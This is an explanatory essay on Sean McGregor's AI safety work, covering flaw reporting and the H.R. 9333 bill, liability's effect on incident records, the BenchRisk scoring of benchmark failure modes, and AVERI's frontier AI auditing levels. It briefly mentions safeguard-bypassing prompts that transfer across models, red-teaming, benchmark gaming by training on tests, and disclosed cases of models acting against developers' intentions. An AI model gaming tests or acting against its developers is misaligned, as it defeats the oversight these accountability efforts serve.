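An incident database can record a problem only after something has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong. A flaw is a defect in an AI system that could cause harm, whether or not it has yet done so, and people outside the company often find it. McGregor was one of Shayne Longpre's 33 co-authors on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The paper argued that AI lagged far behind software security, where outsiders have established ways to report a weakness. Someone who gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions may have broken the company's terms of service by doing so, and may not know whom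 to tell.

Longpre and colleagues asked researchers to follow agreed rules of engagement and to file standardised reports, so that a company can reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. They asked companies to accept reports on a broad range of flaws, well beyond security, and to give researchers who act in good faith a "safe harbor" from legal action. They also wanted shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected, because a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models.

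Publicising a flaw could help attackers, so security researchers tell the company first and publish once there is a fix. This works less well for AI because retraining may only partly remove a behaviour, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Congress has taken up part of the proposal. On 18 June 2026, Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST support voluntary flaw reporting and set up a national database of flaws, either as a new database or as part of an existing one. The amendment defines a flaw much as Longpre and colleagues did, as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects,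 whether or not harm occurs. But it does not give researchers a safe harbor or require companies to accept their reports.

The bill does less about incidents. NIST would bring people together to consider a voluntary process, keep security incidents distinct from safety incidents, and assess whether tracking them would be useful and worth the cost. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the date as 25 June. There has been no sign of a full House vote since, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. According to Congresswoman Ross's office, the same committee approved an earlier bill of hers, with "Incident Reporting" in its title, in 2024. That bill never became law.

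### Lawsuits and the reluctance to keep records

Two days before the committee's vote, McGregor published his essay on why companies and governments had not joined the AIID in the way he had hoped. Companies know the most about their own failures, but an incident record by definition documents harm, and a plaintiff needs a harm to sue for damages. A company may have to hand over the record in a lawsuit, and the more candid and detailed it is, the more it helps the plaintiff's lawyers. McGregor pointed to a jury's decision in March 2026 that Meta and Google were liable in a trial over social media addiction, with some two thousand similar suits pending, and to suits against AI companies over suicides.

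He therefore advised companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. If a chatbot had encouraged a user's delusions, for instance, the engineers might be required to test long conversations for this behaviour without being told what had happened. McGregor is working with Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, on how to organise this. Many companies already collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm.

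This would probably make individual products safer, but it sacrifices much of the AIID's purpose, because competitors can't learn from a requirement that stays inside one company. Involving lawyers can also make documents privileged, which keeps them from injured people and the public.

The advice is also in tension with his earlier view that legal pressure improves safety. In 2020 he counted among the database's advantages that a company with access to it could no longer claim ignorance, which matters most in court. His biography on the database's site describes an interest in making AI risks insurable, and companies have little reason to buy liability insurance unless somebody can sue them. The two positions are compatible if liability encourages companies to prevent harm but also discourages them from recording it. The remedy would then be to protect certain records while leaving victims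 free to sue. US law does something similar in aviation, McGregor's usual model. It keeps the official accident board's reports out of civil suits for damages, but crash victims can still sue the airline. His essay calls for a "blameless" safety culture like aviation's but doesn't propose such a law. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers. If McGregor is right, the bill would also make them warier of keeping records.

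McGregor advised governments to begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and to label the data clearly as security data. Governments have collected information on software weaknesses for decades, and companies broadly accept that this helps them. He expected a much harder political fight over collecting data on harms, because it would increase powerful companies' liabilities.

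Others want mandatory reporting of all serious harms, and two months earlier McGregor had put his name to a proposal that went further. Abraham and colleagues recommended extending the EU AI Act's reporting duty to every type of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity. They also suggested liability protections for companies that disclose near misses. McGregor's essay is advice on what is politically achievable, so he could consistently hold both views. But a government that started with security and never got past that stage would miss the wrongful accusations in the Netherlands, the biased credit score and the chatbot that encourages self-harm, because none of these are security incidents.

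On the day of the committee's vote, a House Republican introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to tell the federal government about serious safety failures as well as security breaches, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). The bill appears to be H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Mandatory safety reporting evidently has some support in both parties, though introducing a bill is easy and McGregor's political forecast was about passing one.

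Companies have also become somewhat more open. In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). At the same time, it disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). Later that month, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies, many times the AIID's total. Companies therefore do keep records on a large scale, but most of these incidents had caused no known harm in the real world. That makes them closer to McGregor's "incident analogues" than to the incidents he thinks companies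 are afraid to record.

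## Testing and auditing AI systems at UL, MLCommons and AVERI, 2022 to 2026

Alongside the incident database, McGregor worked on ways to find AI failures before they happened. After Syntiant, he co-founded Alignment Labs, a startup that tested machine learning systems, with Jesse Hostetler, another Oregon State graduate. According to the Digital Safety Research Institute's *About Us* page, Hostetler spent 2022 developing the startup's testing platform, Dyff. McGregor told Into AI Safety that the company began with computer vision and decision-making algorithms, before most people had heard of large language models, and that the same technology also worked for them.

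*Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) sets out the thinking behind this work. Organisations mostly check whether AI systems follow rules by having people review documents. McGregor and Hostetler wanted to turn the rules into datasets and automatic tests that engineers could run throughout a product's life. A rule against racial bias in face recognition, for instance, might become a set of labelled photographs and a limit on how far error rates may differ between groups. They argued that this would keep a system in "a continuous state of assured compliance". That is true only if the tests measure what the rule is meant to achieve, and much of McGregor's later work concerns tests that fail to do so.

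By his account, the safety organisation UL bought the startup's intellectual property and placed it in its nonprofit arm, UL Research Institutes. Hostetler joined the nonprofit's Digital Safety Research Institute in 2023 and continued to develop Dyff there. UL had launched the institute in February 2022 and that September appointed Jill Crisman, who came from the US Defense Department, as executive director, according to UL Research Institutes (2022). McGregor was the institute's director of advanced testing research and did not run it, although his biography for a 2024 OECD conference calls him "founding director".

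Besides Dyff and its engineering work on the incident database, the institute planned with the Allen Institute for AI to "red-team" the latter's open language models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave (UL Research Institutes, *Truly Open Large Language Model Safety Partnership Launches*). It and Northwestern University also sponsored eight research projects at seven institutions (UL Research Institutes, *Digital Safety Research Institute Partnering to Fund New Research*). Both announcements describe intentions rather than findings, so they are weak evidence of what the institute achieved. McGregor left the institute in March 2025.

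### Why a high score may mean little

McGregor thinks AI developers have largely ruined the benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, used to score and compare AI systems. Developers train their models towards the popular benchmarks. He accepts that the models often learn the skills involved, but the scores are then of little use for predicting how a model will handle anything else. He told Into AI Safety that the field was "drunk on progress" and compared it to psychology during its replication crisis, when researchers repeated published experiments and often failed to find the reported effects.

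The textbook safeguard is to set aside part of the data, train on the rest and test on the part the model has not seen. This works less well for language models, which train on so much of the internet that published test questions often end up in their training data. McGregor's other objection applies even when the test data is new to the model. If a developer photographs Californian roads in summer and sets aside a tenth of the pictures for testing, a good score on that tenth shows that the system can handle California in summer, but not how it would handle snow in Boston. Safety depends heavily on how a system handles such unfamiliar conditions, as with the Chinese camera system that mistook a face on a bus for a jaywalker.

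In the Berkman Klein Center's *Meet the Fellows* (2025), he went further, saying that building more powerful AI is "in direct conflict" with the methods needed to understand its risks. This seems too strong, because the conflict arises when developers can train on a test or tune their systems to it, and his own research found that test makers can do much to prevent this.

### MLCommons and a benchmark for benchmarks

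That research grew out of MLCommons. McGregor likes working through an industry association because companies need reliable measurements to sell their products. A company whose chatbot is safer than its rivals' can't profit from this until customers have a score they trust.

In 2024 MLCommons released version 0.5 of a safety benchmark for chatbots. Its makers noticed many ways in which it could give people a false sense of safety, and they started a list of issues and fixes. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on the next version, AILuminate, and the list grew. It became BenchRisk, which McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, used to score 26 benchmarks. BenchRisk estimates how well a benchmark guards against misleading someone who relies on it, for example to decide whether a model is safe to deploy. It works as follows:

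1. List the "failure modes", or ways in which a benchmark could mislead its users. The team found 57 and sorted them into five groups: the benchmark gets worse with time (longevity), its scores are biased (correctness), it leaves out too much of what it claims to cover (comprehensiveness), its scores vary by chance (consistency), or people misunderstand them (intelligibility).
2. Give each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1. Assume at first that it is certain to happen, which means a likelihood of 1.
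3. List the precautions that benchmark makers could take, and estimate the share of the severity or likelihood that each removes. The team listed 196.
4. Check which precautions a benchmark has taken, and award points for the risk they remove. Add up the points in each group and scale the total so that 100 means no known risk remains.

For a failure mode of severity s, the points are

s × [1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… × (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)…]

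where each a is the share of the likelihood that one precaution removes, and each b is the share of the severity. For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, they can keep adjusting a model until it passes. BenchRisk gives this a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts such runs, which BenchRisk estimates cuts the likelihood by 70%, so it earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points. The formula treats precautions as independent. Two that close the same loophole would earn more than they should.

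Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Longevity | Mean of all five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Chatbot safety | 75 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | Learning new skills from puzzles, with secret questions | 52 | 61 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 4 | 51 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers | 0 | 49 |
| MLCommons 0.5 | Chatbot safety | 21 | 41 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 11 | 40 |
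| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | 0 | 38 |

The other 24 benchmarks all scored 28 or less for longevity, far below AILuminate and ARC-AGI-Private. McGregor and colleagues attribute this more to academic habits than to carelessness. Researchers publish their test questions so that others can check and build on their work, but this also lets developers train on them. AILuminate requires more secrecy because it uses an AI model to judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe. A developer who obtained that model could build it into a product, block every answer it rated unsafe and get a perfect score.

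Coverage was another common weakness. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no precaution against defining their task too broadly to cover it properly.

AILuminate's first place deserves some suspicion. People who had worked on it helped create BenchRisk, and much of BenchRisk's original list of problems came from AILuminate. AILuminate's makers also entered their own answers, which the BenchRisk team confirmed. The team scored most other benchmarks from public documents and could have missed undocumented precautions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge both biases, but MLCommons 0.5 and BBQ also benefited from inside knowledge and did much worse. The gap in longevity is also too large for these biases to explain, since anyone can see whether a benchmark has published its questions.

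Smaller differences between scores mean less because scorers can disagree. When five of the co-authors scored the BBQ benchmark separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions and split three to two on 46. There is also little evidence yet that a benchmark with a high longevity score stays useful for longer. AI systems improved more slowly on ARC-AGI-Private than on the other benchmarks the team compared, but the comparison covered only seven benchmarks.

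McGregor and colleagues want benchmark makers to score their own benchmarks from now on, because the makers know their work best. The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, doubted that they would, since researchers had proposed many such documentation schemes and almost nobody used them. McGregor replied that few benchmarks are meant to guide real-world decisions, and that BenchRisk lets the makers of those few show they have met a higher standard. His team would also keep scoring benchmarks itself, giving some priority to those that AI companies cite when they release models.

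This answers the worry about participation, but benchmark makers who score themselves on BenchRisk won't have to give evidence that they have taken the precautions they claim. McGregor defends this by saying that people who rely on a false claim may be able to sue. He is less willing to accept AI companies' claims without evidence.

BenchRisk will need to expand to cover McGregor's current work at MLCommons on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Developers often test agents in simulated environments, but the team left failures specific to simulators for future work.

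### What AVERI means by an audit

Keeping a benchmark secret protects it from developers, but everyone else then has to trust whoever runs the test. Miles Brundage, McGregor's co-founder at AVERI, who previously spent seven years at OpenAI, writes that auditors could apply BenchRisk to a company's internal tests and report on their quality while keeping the data confidential.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026. It studies how audits should work, builds tools for them and plans some pilots, but does not intend to sell audits. McGregor is its lead research engineer and a co-author of its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and of how its systems and practices compare with the relevant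 standards. Auditors must have access to confidential information. The proposal covers companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best.

The audit should cover the whole company, because a sound finding about one product can still mislead. A public chatbot may have good safeguards while employees use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions, or while the company stores its models where thieves could copy them.

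The paper proposes that auditors examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 latest entries in McGregor's incident database. The four categories covered everything except minor harms and incidents that did not involve the most advanced general-purpose systems. The second exception applies to a large share of the database as a whole. For example, these audits would not cover an algorithm like the one in the Dutch benefits scandal.

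Audits also differ in how much they can establish, so the paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | Length | What auditors do | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test one system and largely accept the company's account of the rest | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Read internal documents, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
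| 3, high | Several years | Monitor all models and major decisions, with full access | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Add tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are the paper's forecasts from January 2026, and the two later ones assumed that large investments would come soon. The paper recommends level 1 for every company in its scope and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced. Level 2 audits can expose negligence, such as a company skipping its own safety checks, but the auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. The audits AVERI recommends for now would therefore probably miss a company that set out to hide a dangerous model.

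*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Its donors include the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company and some current and former employees of leading AI companies, though no executives. No donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) says that AVERI accepts this free use but takes no cash from these developers. This limits the companies' influence but leaves some indirect ties, since their employees often own shares and an insurer of AI risks gains from more audits.

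The paper proposes stricter rules for auditors. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company under audit, and people who move between auditors and AI companies should observe a cooling-off period. Payment must not depend on the result, and from level 3 upwards it must come from someone other than the company.

### How far the comparison with accounting goes

McGregor models AI audits on financial ones. Investors can't inspect a company's bank accounts, so they rely on an outside firm that can. That firm is usually a business paid by the company it checks, which gives it a motive to be lenient. McGregor argues that liability keeps it honest, because investors can sue an auditor that approves accounts listing money the company never had. Enron's auditor effectively ceased to exist after the company's fraud came out. McGregor says this combination of payment and liability "seems to work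 adequately".

The comparison holds best for confidentiality. Companies routinely let accountants see secrets that would be valuable to a competitor. AI companies' need to protect their technology is therefore a reason to control auditors' access carefully, but a weak reason to refuse it.

The comparison with accounting is less convincing on incentives. Brundage, McGregor and their colleagues are more pessimistic about accounting than McGregor was on the podcast. They point out that conflicts of interest persisted after the post-Enron reforms, and that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Liability may also be a weaker threat in AI. A financial auditor can check whether money is in a bank account, but if a model causes harm a year after passing an audit, it may be very hard to show that a competent auditor would have seen the danger.

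Financial and AI auditing also differ in their methods. McGregor noted that accountants have had double-entry bookkeeping for centuries, while large language models had been around for about five years. Financial accounts describe a period that has ended, but an AI company can change its model the day after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change. McGregor said in late 2025 that AI auditing was not yet a profession, and he doubted that selling audits made sense until it was.

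### Who will demand audits

McGregor tells newcomers to AI safety to choose between two ways of working. In the "market mode", they make safety something that customers will pay for. In the "regulatory mode", they use the law to stop profitable harms, as governments do with addictive drugs. He warns against trying the regulatory mode from inside a company, because companies have "really great immune systems" against employees who want them to earn less for the sake of safety.

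He tries to work in both modes because they depend on each other and on measurement. Customers can reward safety only if they can see it, so he helps MLCommons build benchmarks. Some dangerous products will sell well anyway, so governments need rules, and he would like more of them written as code or benchmarks, much as he and Hostetler proposed in 2023. Audits can serve both investors and governments. However, McGregor leads a project at an industry association while helping to run an institute that needs to be independent of the same industry. This tension will matter more if AVERI's pilots lead it to judge particular companies.

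Brundage expects demand from investors, insurers and businesses that buy AI. In late 2025, insurers were starting to exclude AI from their policies. McGregor welcomed the exclusions because they leave the risk with the companies that create it and can reduce it. That November, UL's for-profit company, UL Solutions (2025), began offering safety certification for products that use AI.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These commitments are voluntary, but Illinois has passed a law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first such state law.

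The White House's minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first auditors may therefore have to start work without knowing what to check against.

They may also struggle to stay independent with so few clients. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm that audited only these six companies, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested either a higher limit for AI or auditors that also take on other work. Large accounting firms have many other clients but would need to bring in people who know how to test AI.
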